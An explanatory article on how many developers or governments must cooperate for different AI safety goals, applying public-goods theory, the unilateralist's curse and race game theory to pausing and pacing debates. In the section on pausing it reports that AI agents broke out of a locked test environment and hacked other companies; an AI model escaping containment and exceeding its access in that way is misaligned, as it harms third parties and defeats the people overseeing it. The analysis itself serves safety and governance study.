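# How Much Agreement Different AI Safety Goals Require

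## What does it mean for a safety goal to need a certain degree of coordination?

AI safety is the effort to prevent accidents, misuse and other harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A small number of companies build the most capable systems, governments regulate or restrict them, and the consequences affect people who had no part in either. Many safety goals therefore depend on coordination, in which separate actors adjust their conduct to one another to reach a goal. The number of actors who must coordinate varies widely between goals.

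Two examples show how wide the range is. Suppose ten companies each have a model that could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, and the goal is that no such model's weights ever become public. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone who has them can run the model and retrain it to remove its safeguards. A model whose developer has published the weights is called an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it, because copies are on machines the developer does not control. If nine companies keep their weights secret and the tenth publishes its own, the goal has failed permanently.

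Now take the goal of discovering a better test for whether a model is deceiving the people who train it. One team can do this for everyone, and the discovery is just as useful if the other nine ignore the problem or work on it and fail. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the strategy of Anthropic, the AI company he leads, partly in these terms: once a company publishes a safety technique, its competitors can adopt it. Economists call the weights example a weakest-link goal and the test example a best-shot goal.

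The degree of coordination that a goal requires is the smallest set of actors, by number or by weight, whose compliance is enough to reach it whatever the other actors do. The degree also determines how many refusals would prevent the goal from being reached. If any *k* actors out of *n* are enough, and fewer are not, then *n* − *k* + 1 refusals prevent it. With ten companies, for example, one refusal prevents a goal that requires all of them to comply, while a goal that any one of them can achieve fails only if all ten refuse.

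A safety goal must be stated exactly before anyone can count how many parties need to cooperate to achieve it. Developing a better test for deception takes one team, but getting every developer to run the test before releasing a model requires all of them to cooperate. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that both overestimating and underestimating the coordination required waste effort. Diplomats waste time on an international agreement for something individual organisations could do, and campaigners waste time pressing single firms to do what only international coordination can achieve.

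### The scale, from one actor to all

The size of the group matters as much as the fraction. A frontier developer is a company training AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, covers the five largest: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. The table applies the scale to these five developers and to the 193 member states of the United Nations.

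| Degree | Who has to comply | Of 5 developers | Of 193 governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One actor | Any one that is able to do the job | 1 | 1 |
| A few leaders | The most capable, usually by name | 2 or 3 | A handful |
| Simple majority | More than half | 3 | 97 |
| Qualified majority | A fixed share above half, here two thirds | 4 | 129 |
| Near-unanimity | All but a few whose refusal is tolerable | 4 | All but a handful |
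| Unanimity | Every one | 5 | 193 |

In a group of five developers, some levels of agreement overlap, because four developers are both a two-thirds majority and near-unanimity. "A few leaders" and "a simple majority" are different requirements even when both mean three developers, because any three can form a majority but the leaders are specific developers.

People can also disagree about who belongs to the group. In *China is scared of AI*, a New York Times opinion column, Kyle Chan (2026) writes that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot have models nearly as powerful as those of Anthropic and OpenAI. If these three count, the group grows from five to eight, a simple majority rises from three to five, and a two-thirds majority rises from four to six.

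### Pausing, pacing and recursive self-improvement

Much of the debate in 2026 has been about the speed of AI development, particularly recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems are used to build more capable ones and people do less and less of the work. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this was starting to happen across the industry and could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

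A pause temporarily stops some kind of AI development. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a scheme in which frontier developers that have paused resume only once they reach certain safety thresholds. A company can also pause alone. OpenAI did so in July 2026, after its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke out of a locked test environment and hacked into other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the company stopped its own model training.

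Pacing limits the speed of development without stopping it. For Amodei, it means that companies continue training models but take adequate time to align and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators confirm this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, uses the word similarly. He expects progress to remain rapid but slower than it could be, according to the Associated Press report *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

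Building the means to slow down is a separate goal. In July, employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,386 signatures. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the statement does not call for a stop or a pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also reads it as a request to prepare mechanisms for later use. The signatures should therefore be counted as support for building these tools, not for a pause.

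### Compliance, consent and sacrifice

The question "how much agreement does this need?" combines three questions: how many actors must comply (do what the goal requires), how many must consent (agree to it), and how much each must give up.

The four versions of *Coordinated Pausing* show that compliance and consent are different. Suppose the goal is for five developers to stop training when a model shows dangerous capabilities.

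- In the voluntary version, each developer decides for itself, under pressure from the public.
- In the version by agreement, the participating developers promise one another to pause under certain conditions.
- In the version with a shared auditor, one auditor tests the models of several developers, and all of them pause if any model fails. Each developer consents once, in advance, and may later have to stop because of a competitor's model.
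- In the legal version, the law obliges developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

Five developers have to comply in every version, but the legal version requires the legislature's agreement instead of theirs.

Governments have already secured compliance of this sort. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. It also reports that OpenAI had to postpone the general release of GPT-5.6 and offer limited access in tiers, because officials judged its capabilities similar to those that had prompted the earlier restrictions on Anthropic. Both cases involved access to finished models, which is easier to limit than training, but they show that governments do not always need a company's agreement.

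Companies also sometimes consent to a measure without fully complying with it. In September, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and Altman said that OpenAI would follow. Mowshowitz, in a later post (thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*), judges that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. This is one observer's assessment, but if it is right, treating the two promises as two cases of compliance overstates how much the companies have done.

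Signing a statement may not show what the signer wants. Danny Sawyer of Google signed the July statement even though he thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. According to The Decoder, he signed because he thinks a planned approach is better than a panicked one. Refusals are ambiguous too. Amodei calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable, and thezvi wants him to say whether he would still object if all relevant parties took part. The answer matters because a company that refuses because it expects others to carry on may change its mind as more participants join, while one that thinks the goal itself is mistaken will refuse however many join.

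People whose compliance a plan does not need may still claim a right to consent to it. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that Amodei's plan would let a handful of powerful companies in one country set the limits for everybody, the Los Angeles Times reports. His complaint would still apply even if those companies could make the plan work on their own. The degree of coordination measures only the smallest group that can reach a goal, not who is entitled to decide on it.

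Some agreements require a larger sacrifice than others without requiring more parties. Amodei describes four agreements that the United States and its adversaries might reach, from easiest to hardest. The first is a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. The second is testing models before release, possibly through a global standards body, and the third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The hardest is full pacing or a pause, in which governments substantially limit the overall rate of development. The same governments could sign all four, but they would give up more of their advantage with each step. Amodei argues that they would give up relatively little under the speed limit, much as Cold War caps on missiles let each side keep its deterrent.

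The same rule can also burden some parties more than others. According to Chan, Chinese companies believe that runaway self-improvement is still a long way off and are trying to catch up with American models. A slowdown would require them to stop trying to catch up in order to avert a danger they consider distant. Climate negotiators faced a similar problem when developing countries feared that limits on emissions would hold back their growth. Blomquist and colleagues recall the principle that resulted, "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which countries share a goal but carry different burdens.

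### Counting heads and counting weight

A head count treats all actors as equal, but in AI they are far from equal. One common correction is to weight each actor by its share of AI computing power, or compute, meaning the specialised chips that companies use to train and run models. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article whose figures are approximate, puts the United States at about 75 percent of the world's AI compute, China at 15 percent and the European Union at 5 percent. The United States and China are therefore only 2 of 193 governments, or about 1 percent, but have about 90 percent of the compute. An agreement signed by all the other 191 governments would cover only about 10 percent.

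Weighting also shows who can block a goal. On these figures, a goal that needs the holders of 80 percent of compute to comply would fail if the United States refused, but not if China refused, since the remaining holders would have 85 percent. If the goal needed 90 percent, either country could block it alone.

Companies' share of the world's AI compute depends on whether one counts the chips they own or the chips they use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Of these owners, only Google and Meta are also among the five largest frontier developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and that the leading developers together probably used less than half, though their share may become much larger within a few years. A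 promise by those developers about their own computing would therefore probably not have covered more than half of the world's supply.

The gap exists because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI. These suppliers could in principle withhold compute from a developer that broke an agreement. They would have had less leverage over xAI, which owned most of the chips it used and is now part of SpaceX.

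Compute is a reasonable weight when the goal concerns how fast the frontier moves, since training and research use so much of it. It is a worse measure of what an actor can already do. With 15 percent of compute, China has built models that Chan places close to the American ones. In the example of the published weights, a company with a tiny share of the world's chips can do as much damage as the largest, because it only has to post a file.

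### Four kinds of actor

Individuals, as citizens and users, do not train frontier models, so for most goals they have nothing to comply with. They can, however, give or withhold their votes, their business and their public support. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, more than 50,000 people signed an open letter on a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, introduced the letter. Such a signature is purely a form of consent, since it stops no training run unless a company or a government acts on it. Open-weight models are an exception, because their users decide whether the safeguards stay in place.

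Practitioners, the researchers and engineers who build the systems, can withhold their labour, tell outsiders what they know, and choose between employers. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He has a reason to think well of his own company's influence.

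Companies decide what to train, how to test it, who can inspect it and whether to publish the weights, and most safety goals are about these decisions. Companies have less power to coordinate with each other. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination on pacing are legally challenging and will need government support, and his plan includes waivers from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

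Governments can grant such waivers, and they can bind companies without their agreement. They can restrict exports and limit the electricity and water that data centres use. They also decide whether their country joins an international agreement, and in September 2026 neither of the two largest AI powers would endorse a slowdown. President Trump said that slowing down would let China catch up, and Beijing dismissed the companies' appeals as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook", as TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports.

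Since governments have authority over companies, the number of parties that must consent to an agreement can depend on whether companies or governments make it. The five developers on Epoch AI's list all belong to American companies, while DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot are Chinese. A voluntary agreement among them needs the consent of all eight companies. If each state enforces the agreement at home, two governments have to consent, and the same eight companies still have to comply.

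## Why do some goals need everyone and others only one actor?

The number of companies or governments that must comply with an agreement depends on how their separate efforts combine. Economists study this as part of the theory of public goods. One person's use of a public good leaves no less for anybody else, and nobody can exclude others from it. The economist Scott Barrett gives stargazing as an example in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). If a town dims its street lights, everyone nearby sees more stars, including people who did nothing to help. Protection from an AI disaster similarly benefits countries and companies that made no effort to prevent one.

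The supply of a public good can be the sum of everyone's contributions, as economists traditionally assumed, but Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that the smallest or the largest contribution sometimes determines it. The table gives these three rules and a fourth, the step rule, under which contributions achieve nothing until they reach a certain total. In the formulas, *xᵢ* is what actor *i* contributes and *X* is the amount of the good everyone receives. As an example, five laboratories spend 2, 4, 5, 7 and 12 hours on a safety task.

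| Type of goal | Formula | What sets the result | Result | Result if the first laboratory does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | *X* = min(*x₁*, …, *xₙ*) | The smallest contribution | 2 | 0 |
| Best-shot | *X* = max(*x₁*, …, *xₙ*) | The largest contribution | 12 | 12 |
| Additive | *X* = *x₁* + … + *xₙ* | The sum | 30 | 28 |
| Threshold | *X* = 1 if *x₁* + … + *xₙ* ≥ *T*, otherwise 0 | Whether the sum reaches *T*, here 25 | 1 (met) | 1 (met) |

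If the laboratory giving 12 hours stopped instead, the threshold goal would fail, even though four of the five were still contributing.

Many real cases lie between these rules. In a correction to his article, Hirshleifer (1985) ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight, so that *X* = *w₁x₁* + *w₂x₂* + … + *wₙxₙ*. This formula gives the sum if every weight is 1, and the minimum if the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0. If the weights fall from 1 to ½ to ¼ and so on, every laboratory's effort counts, but an extra hour from the laxest laboratory counts most.

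The rule also affects how much people choose to contribute. Under the weakest-link rule, giving more than the least generous member gains nothing and giving less hurts everyone, so people have a reason to match one another. Under the best-shot rule, one person's success makes everybody else's effort unnecessary, which encourages free riding, or enjoying the benefit without contributing. Hirshleifer therefore concluded that groups undersupply best-shot goods the most and weakest-link goods the least, with additive goods in between. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this with participants who contributed in turn, and the results strongly supported it. AI developers may do worse than these participants because they often cannot see how much care their competitors are taking.

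Barrett's *Why cooperate?* (2007) applies the same types to countries. Anomaly's (2009) review of the book describes them as a spectrum from goods that one country can supply to goods that need every country. One country could build a missile system to divert an asteroid. Eradicating polio needs every country, because the disease must disappear everywhere. Slowing climate change lies between the two because it needs the large emitters but not Monaco or Montenegro, which emit too little to matter. Barrett also devotes chapters to mutual restraint, in which states agree on what not to do, and to global standards, in which they agree on what to do.

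An actor that can supply a good alone may not want to. In his 2006 chapter, Barrett considers a good that costs *C* and is worth *B₁* to the country that values it most. If *B₁* is greater than *C*, that country has reason to pay for the good alone. If *B₁* is smaller than *C* but all countries together would gain more than *C*, several have to share the cost. The polio vaccines met the first condition. An American charity funded the research for Americans, and the whole world now uses the results. Vaccines for tropical diseases often do not meet it, because the countries that could afford the research do not have the diseases. AI companies have a similar reason to pay for research that makes their own products reliable, and less reason to study dangers that would fall mostly on other people.

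### Which rule applies to which safety goal?

Keeping dangerous weights secret is a weakest-link goal only if publishing them would do harm, which supporters of open-weight models often dispute. Anomaly criticises Barrett for treating some contested policies, such as a ban on genetic enhancement, as public goods. He thinks the framework is useful for outcomes that everyone can recognise as beneficial, whatever their moral views. Preventing the spread of a model that helps people make biological weapons probably meets this condition, but banning all powerful open-weight models does not.

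In their study of AI safety as a global public good, Blomquist and colleagues treat basic safety capabilities and monitoring as weakest-link goods. They suggest prioritizing these in every jurisdiction where anyone develops or deploys AI. They compare this to disease surveillance, which has to be worldwide because an outbreak in one place can spread to others. This probably overstates how many countries matter. A country whose residents only use a foreign company's model over the internet cannot publish the model's weights, so for the goal of preventing publication, it is more like Monaco in the climate example.

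The comparison with disease is more useful for showing why weak links fail. Barrett reports that about $100 million in international aid for eradicating smallpox produced benefits of about $1.35 billion a year. The campaign still nearly failed, and some poor countries lacked the means to eliminate the disease themselves. A small AI developer with poor security may likewise need help more than pressure.

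Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, is partly a best-shot goal. Blomquist and colleagues classify breakthroughs in robustness and in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) as best-shot. However, much research is additive because it consists of small findings that accumulate. If every developer has to apply a new method before anyone is safe, applying it is a weakest-link goal, even if discovering it was a best-shot goal.

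Incident reporting is mostly additive. Each report of an accident or near miss adds to what everybody can learn, and a few missing reports do little damage. But when a danger is already spreading, a single failure to warn others can cause great harm. Barrett describes how Chinese authorities kept the outbreak of the respiratory disease SARS secret, and it spread around the world within weeks. International rules at the time required reports only of plague, cholera and yellow fever, so China had no legal duty to report it. A scheme that collects statistics on AI accidents could work with most developers taking part, but one that warns of a fast-spreading attack by AI agents would need nearly all of them.

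Common test standards are harder to classify. One organisation can write a test, but the test becomes more useful as more developers use it, because people can then compare the results. Some standards need no enforcement. Barrett notes that Gibraltar began driving on the right in 1929 and Sweden in 1967 because matching their neighbours reduced accidents. A strict AI test is different because it costs money and may delay a product, so a developer can gain by avoiding it.

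For this reason, Blomquist and colleagues treat safety assessment standards as an aggregate effort, their term for an additive goal. They warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with less burdensome rules. Pollution controls have a similar problem. Barrett explains that when some countries reduce their emissions, polluting industries become more competitive elsewhere and emissions there rise. Adding up the participants' efforts would therefore overstate what they achieve.

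### When safety research also makes AI more capable

Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox" in which safety measures often require advanced AI capabilities and may help create them. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, could help people oversee AI systems, but it could also help developers build more powerful and riskier ones.

They regard some safety work as clearly separable from capability research, including tools that detect harmful content, incident-response procedures, access controls and shutdown mechanisms. They consider technical alignment research, reliability improvements and scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check) much harder to separate. Evaluation frameworks appear on both lists because some need sophisticated AI reasoning and others do not.

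One team's success at a best-shot goal protects everyone only if the team shares it. A company or government may keep a safety discovery secret if it would also make competitors' models more capable. Sharing the discovery helps other developers control their models, but they may also build more dangerous ones. Blomquist and colleagues suggest sharing through trusted intermediaries, or disclosing the principles of a method without its sensitive details. They also warn of "safety-washing", in which actors describe capability advances as safety work. A company that did this could appear to contribute to a safety goal while making it harder to reach.

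### An example with ten developers

Developers can usually only reduce the chance of a loss-of-control disaster, in which people can no longer stop or correct an AI system. Each developer that does so lowers the total risk, even though preventing every such disaster looks like a weakest-link goal because it fails if one happens anywhere.

Suppose that ten developers each have a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and that a safety standard would reduce this to 1 percent for each developer that adopts it. A year passes without disaster only if all ten avoid causing one. If their risks are independent and *k* developers adopt the standard, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99*ᵏ* × 0.95¹⁰⁻*ᵏ*.

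| Developers that adopt the standard | Chance of at least one disaster in a year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.1% |
| 3 | 32.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% |
| 7 | 20.1% |
| 9 | 13.2% |
| 10 | 9.6% |

Keeping the risk below 30 percent requires at least four of the ten developers to adopt the standard, so seven would have to refuse for the target to be missed. All ten have to adopt it to keep the risk below 10 percent, and a single refusal is enough to miss that target. The technology, companies and standard are the same in both cases, so the number of developers needed to "prevent disaster" depends on how much risk is considered acceptable.

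A stricter standard can make up for incomplete participation. If it reduced each participating developer's risk to 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent, nine developers could bring the total down to 9.2 percent, meeting the 10 percent target even if one developer refused. But a stricter standard may also lead more developers to refuse.

These are risks for a single year. If all ten developers kept to the original standard for ten years, the chance of at least one disaster would still be 63 percent, so full participation at that standard would not keep the long-term risk low.

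A best-shot goal needs only one actor to succeed, so more participants make success more likely, but none is essential. Suppose five independent teams are looking for a reliable way to detect deception by AI models, and each has a 20 percent chance of finding one. The chance that at least one team succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. If one team gives up, the chance falls only to 59 percent.

### The unilateralist's curse

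A weakest-link goal can fail even when everybody has good intentions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which each member can take an action that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each has to estimate whether the action would help or harm. If it would be harmful, the person most likely to take it is the one who underestimates the harm most. As the group grows, it becomes more likely that somebody will misjudge the harm badly enough to act. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse.

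Suppose that publishing a model's weights would be harmful, and that each of 20 developers with such a model independently has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging publication safe. The chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent, so the chance that at least one publishes is 64 percent. In general, if each of *N* actors independently has a chance *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᴺ*.

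The name "unilateralist's curse" comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, notes that the winner may have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a grazier who imported a few European rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought they would do little harm. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

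The curse can also prevent something good when an agreement needs unanimity, because anyone who wrongly considers the agreement harmful can block it. If ten developers each have a 5 percent chance of making this mistake about a beneficial agreement, the chance that at least one blocks it is 40 percent. The calculation is the same as for harmful releases. Bostrom and colleagues cite vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as a possible real case, although some of these vetoes reflect national interests instead.

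Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They describe several ways to do this:

- **Sharing information.** The actors can exchange their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. This does not always produce agreement, and sometimes the information is itself what would be dangerous to share.
- **Allowing for the curse.** Each actor can ask what the action would be worth if everyone else had judged it more harshly, and act only if it still seems beneficial. In one version of their model, an actor alone should act if its estimate of the value is above 0, but with four actors the estimate should be above 1, which is as large as a typical error.
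- **Deferring to the group.** Each actor can keep its own opinion but follow the law, a majority vote, or its best guess of how a vote would go.

Requiring agreement from even a few others can greatly reduce the risk. In the example with 20 developers, if nobody publishes unless at least one other developer also thinks it is safe, the chance of a harmful release falls from 64 percent to 26 percent. If three have to agree, it falls to 7.5 percent, and if a majority has to agree, it is less than one in a billion. Researchers have sometimes accepted restraint of this kind. In 1974, American microbiologists stopped work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The Asilomar conference produced guidelines the following February.

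The main objection is that people who act against the wishes of their group have often done good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most officials with access to the documents would presumably have opposed the leak, so a vote among them would have stopped him. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action on historical grounds and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support their principle.

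They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also argue that other pressures, such as deference to authority, may have made people too reluctant to act alone in the past, in which case the curse would have partly offset that reluctance. Both replies are plausible, but neither establishes whether today's AI developers are too willing or too reluctant to act alone. The case for deferring to the group seems strongest for publishing weights, since a developer can always publish later but cannot take back weights it has already published.

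It is also hard to decide who belongs to the group. If only developers able to publish a dangerous model can vote, the vote leaves out developers that chose not to build one because they thought it was a bad idea, and people the model could harm. Bostrom and colleagues consider including both, and excluding any actor that intends to ignore the result, but they leave the question open. Following national law does not always solve the problem either, because the most permissive country may allow what all the others forbid.

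### What can move a goal from one type to another?

Defences can reduce the number of developers that have to comply. Suppose that in the ten-developer example, outside defences stop half of all accidents before they become disasters. Each developer's yearly risk falls from 5 to 2.5 percent, or from 1 to 0.5 percent if it follows the standard. The total risk is then 22 percent even if nobody adopts the standard, so keeping the total below 30 percent no longer requires any developer to adopt it. Keeping the total below 10 percent requires eight developers to adopt it instead of ten.

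A country can also often build defences without waiting for others. Barrett observes that because no country can rely on the rest to prevent a bioterrorist attack, countries are likely to spend less on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines. But some defences have weak links of their own. If companies that sell synthetic DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences, a released model may be less useful to someone trying to make a weapon, but only if that person cannot find a company that doesn't screen.

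When some developers are far more capable than others, a goal that seems to need everyone can need only a few leaders. Suppose two of the ten developers are far ahead and each have a 15 percent yearly chance of causing a disaster, while the other eight have 2 percent each. The standard again cuts each developer's risk to a fifth. The total yearly risk is 39 percent if nobody adopts it, 30 percent if only the eight smaller developers do, and 20 percent if only the two leaders do. The two leaders alone can therefore meet a target of below 25 percent, but the other eight alone cannot. If the others catch up, more developers must comply.

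Correlated errors can make participation either less or more important. The 64 percent chance of a harmful release assumes that the 20 developers err independently. If they all rely on the same flawed test, they will be right or wrong together. The chance of a release then falls to 5 percent, but a majority vote would no longer reduce it. Similarly, if the five research teams all pursue the same idea, their combined chance of success may be closer to 20 percent than to 67 percent.

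Correlation can also turn the ten-developer example into a true weakest-link problem. Suppose all ten developers use models with the same hidden flaw. In 5 percent of years, the flaw causes a disaster at every developer that has not adopted the standard, and in a fifth of those years it also causes one at the developers that have. If nobody adopts the standard, the total risk is 5 percent, much lower than the 40.1 percent in the independent case. But the risk is still 5 percent if nine developers adopt the standard, and falls to 1 percent only when the tenth does. Real developers probably fall between this case and the independent one, because they use similar training methods but have different safeguards and staff.

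## Why do groups that want the same result fail to reach the number they need?

If a goal needs seven of ten developers to take part, all ten may want the result and still miss it, because each has to choose without controlling what the others do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, describes two situations that can produce this failure. In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer does best by leaving the sacrifice the goal requires to the others. In the assurance game, each would make the sacrifice if enough others did, but fears making it alone.

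### Two developers

Suppose that developers A and B each choose whether to slow down or race. In the tables, A's payoff comes first, and higher numbers are better. This is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing than by slowing down, regardless of what B does. If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 2 instead of 1. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although both would get 3 if they slowed down together. Trust does not help, because each would gain by racing even if it were certain that the other would slow down.

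In the assurance game, racing alone is worse than slowing down together:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now does best by doing whatever B does. If both slow down, neither gains by switching alone, but the same is true if both race, so they can get stuck racing even though both would do better by slowing down. With these payoffs, A should slow down if it thinks B is at least 50 percent likely to do so. If the payoff for slowing down alone were −5 instead of 1, A would have to think B was at least 87.5 percent likely to slow down.

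Groups in a prisoner's dilemma need a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing, before they will cooperate. In an assurance game, confidence that the others will cooperate can be enough. Pledges that bind only once others join are one way to provide that confidence.

### Many developers and Schelling's *k*

The economist Thomas Schelling extended these games to large groups. His *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) begins with ice hockey players who thought it foolish to play without a helmet but did so because the others did. One player said that if the league required helmets, everybody would wear one and nobody would mind.

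In Schelling's many-player prisoner's dilemma, each person does best by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do, but does better the more others cooperate. Schelling defines *k* as the smallest number of people who can gain by cooperating, compared with nobody cooperating, even if everyone else free rides. The free riders gain more than the cooperators do.

Suppose there are ten developers, and each one that slows down gives all ten a benefit of 1 but loses 2.5 itself. If only two slow down, each has a net loss of 0.5, but if three do, each has a net gain of 0.5, so *k* is 3. Each of the three would still gain 1.5 more by racing while the other two slowed down. The table compares this with an assurance game, in which slowing down becomes more rewarding as more developers do it, perhaps because they share the cost of testing or because customers come to expect it.

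| Other developers slowing down | Payoff from racing, in either game | Payoff from slowing down, prisoner's dilemma | Payoff from slowing down, assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 4.5 | 7 |
| 9 | 9 | 7.5 | 13 |

In the assurance game, *k* is 4, because four developers that slow down together get 1 each instead of 0. But any of the four would get 3 by racing, so the group is not yet stable. A developer is indifferent when five others slow down and prefers to slow down when six do, so once six have slowed down, the remaining four want to join them. An organiser who recruits only *k* developers therefore needs enforcement to keep the group together.

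The size of the whole population can also matter. If there were only five developers with these payoffs, each could have at most four others slowing down, and the assurance game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Schelling describes the many-player prisoner's dilemma as an assurance game with too few players to reach the point where each does better by cooperating. This applies only when the payoffs depend on the number of cooperators. If they depend on the fraction, a smaller group may not have this problem.

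Newcomers affect some kinds of cooperation more than others. Schelling points out that if enough ships hunt whales without limit, whalers who limit their own catch can't benefit from doing so, no matter how many of them there are, but a group of ship owners can pay for a lighthouse however many others use its light. A slowdown in AI development is more like limiting whaling, because a new developer can undo some of its effect, while paying for shared safety tests is more like building the lighthouse.

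A rule can also change what people infer about someone who cooperates. Schelling notes that a hockey player who chooses to wear a helmet may look timid, while nobody thinks this of a baseball player whose league requires one. Similarly, investors may think a company that slows down voluntarily has fallen behind, but they have less reason to think so if the law makes all its competitors slow down too.

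### Which game describes an AI slowdown?

Many writers treat AI development as a prisoner's dilemma. Dasdan (2025) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that it is a many-player version and that coordination will be harder than it was for nuclear weapons. His definition requires that each player does better by refusing to cooperate. Whether this is true of AI depends on what developers and governments believe about the danger and the value of winning.

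*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. A state that races is more likely to get there first, but if it does, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the system. If the winner keeps control, it gets 1 and the other state gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states lose *C*.

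The table shows one state's expected payoffs, calculated with their formulas. The race is winner-takes-all (*W* = 1) between two equally capable states, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

| Cost of losing control, *C* | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Prisoner's dilemma |
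| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 | Assurance game |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pausing is always best |

The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game when *C* rises above about 1.6. When *C* rises above about 8.9, pausing is the best choice whatever the rival does. When *C* is 4, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 31 percent likely to pause.

A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If *W* falls to 0.7, the two boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also makes restraint easier, because a state expects to gain less by cutting corners. If one state is far enough ahead to have an 88 percent chance of winning at equal speed, the leader pauses and the follower races at costs between about 1.4 and 3.6. Chan's account of Chinese companies trying to catch up with American ones suggests that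 this case is realistic.

The two sides may also disagree about the danger, in which case persuading only the more worried side achieves little. Suppose one state rates the harm from losing control at 4 and the other rates it at 1. The second will race whatever the first does. If the first knows this, it will race too, because its payoff is −0.18 if it races and −0.31 if it holds back.

Roussel and colleagues cite polls, expert statements and government action since 2023 as evidence that the perceived cost is rising. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of them work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. The polls show that people are more worried, but not that any government now puts the cost above the boundary.

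*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, a catastrophe would hurt both sides equally, so it cancels out when each decides whether to move first, and both race however large the catastrophe would be. The two models differ on whether one side's restraint makes anyone safer. In Roussel and colleagues' model it does, because a state that pauses may still win and will then win safely. But a state that believes its rival will build the same dangerous system anyway expects catastrophe to be equally likely whatever it does, so only the prize affects its choice. An assurance game therefore requires each side both to fear disaster and to think that its own restraint reduces the danger.

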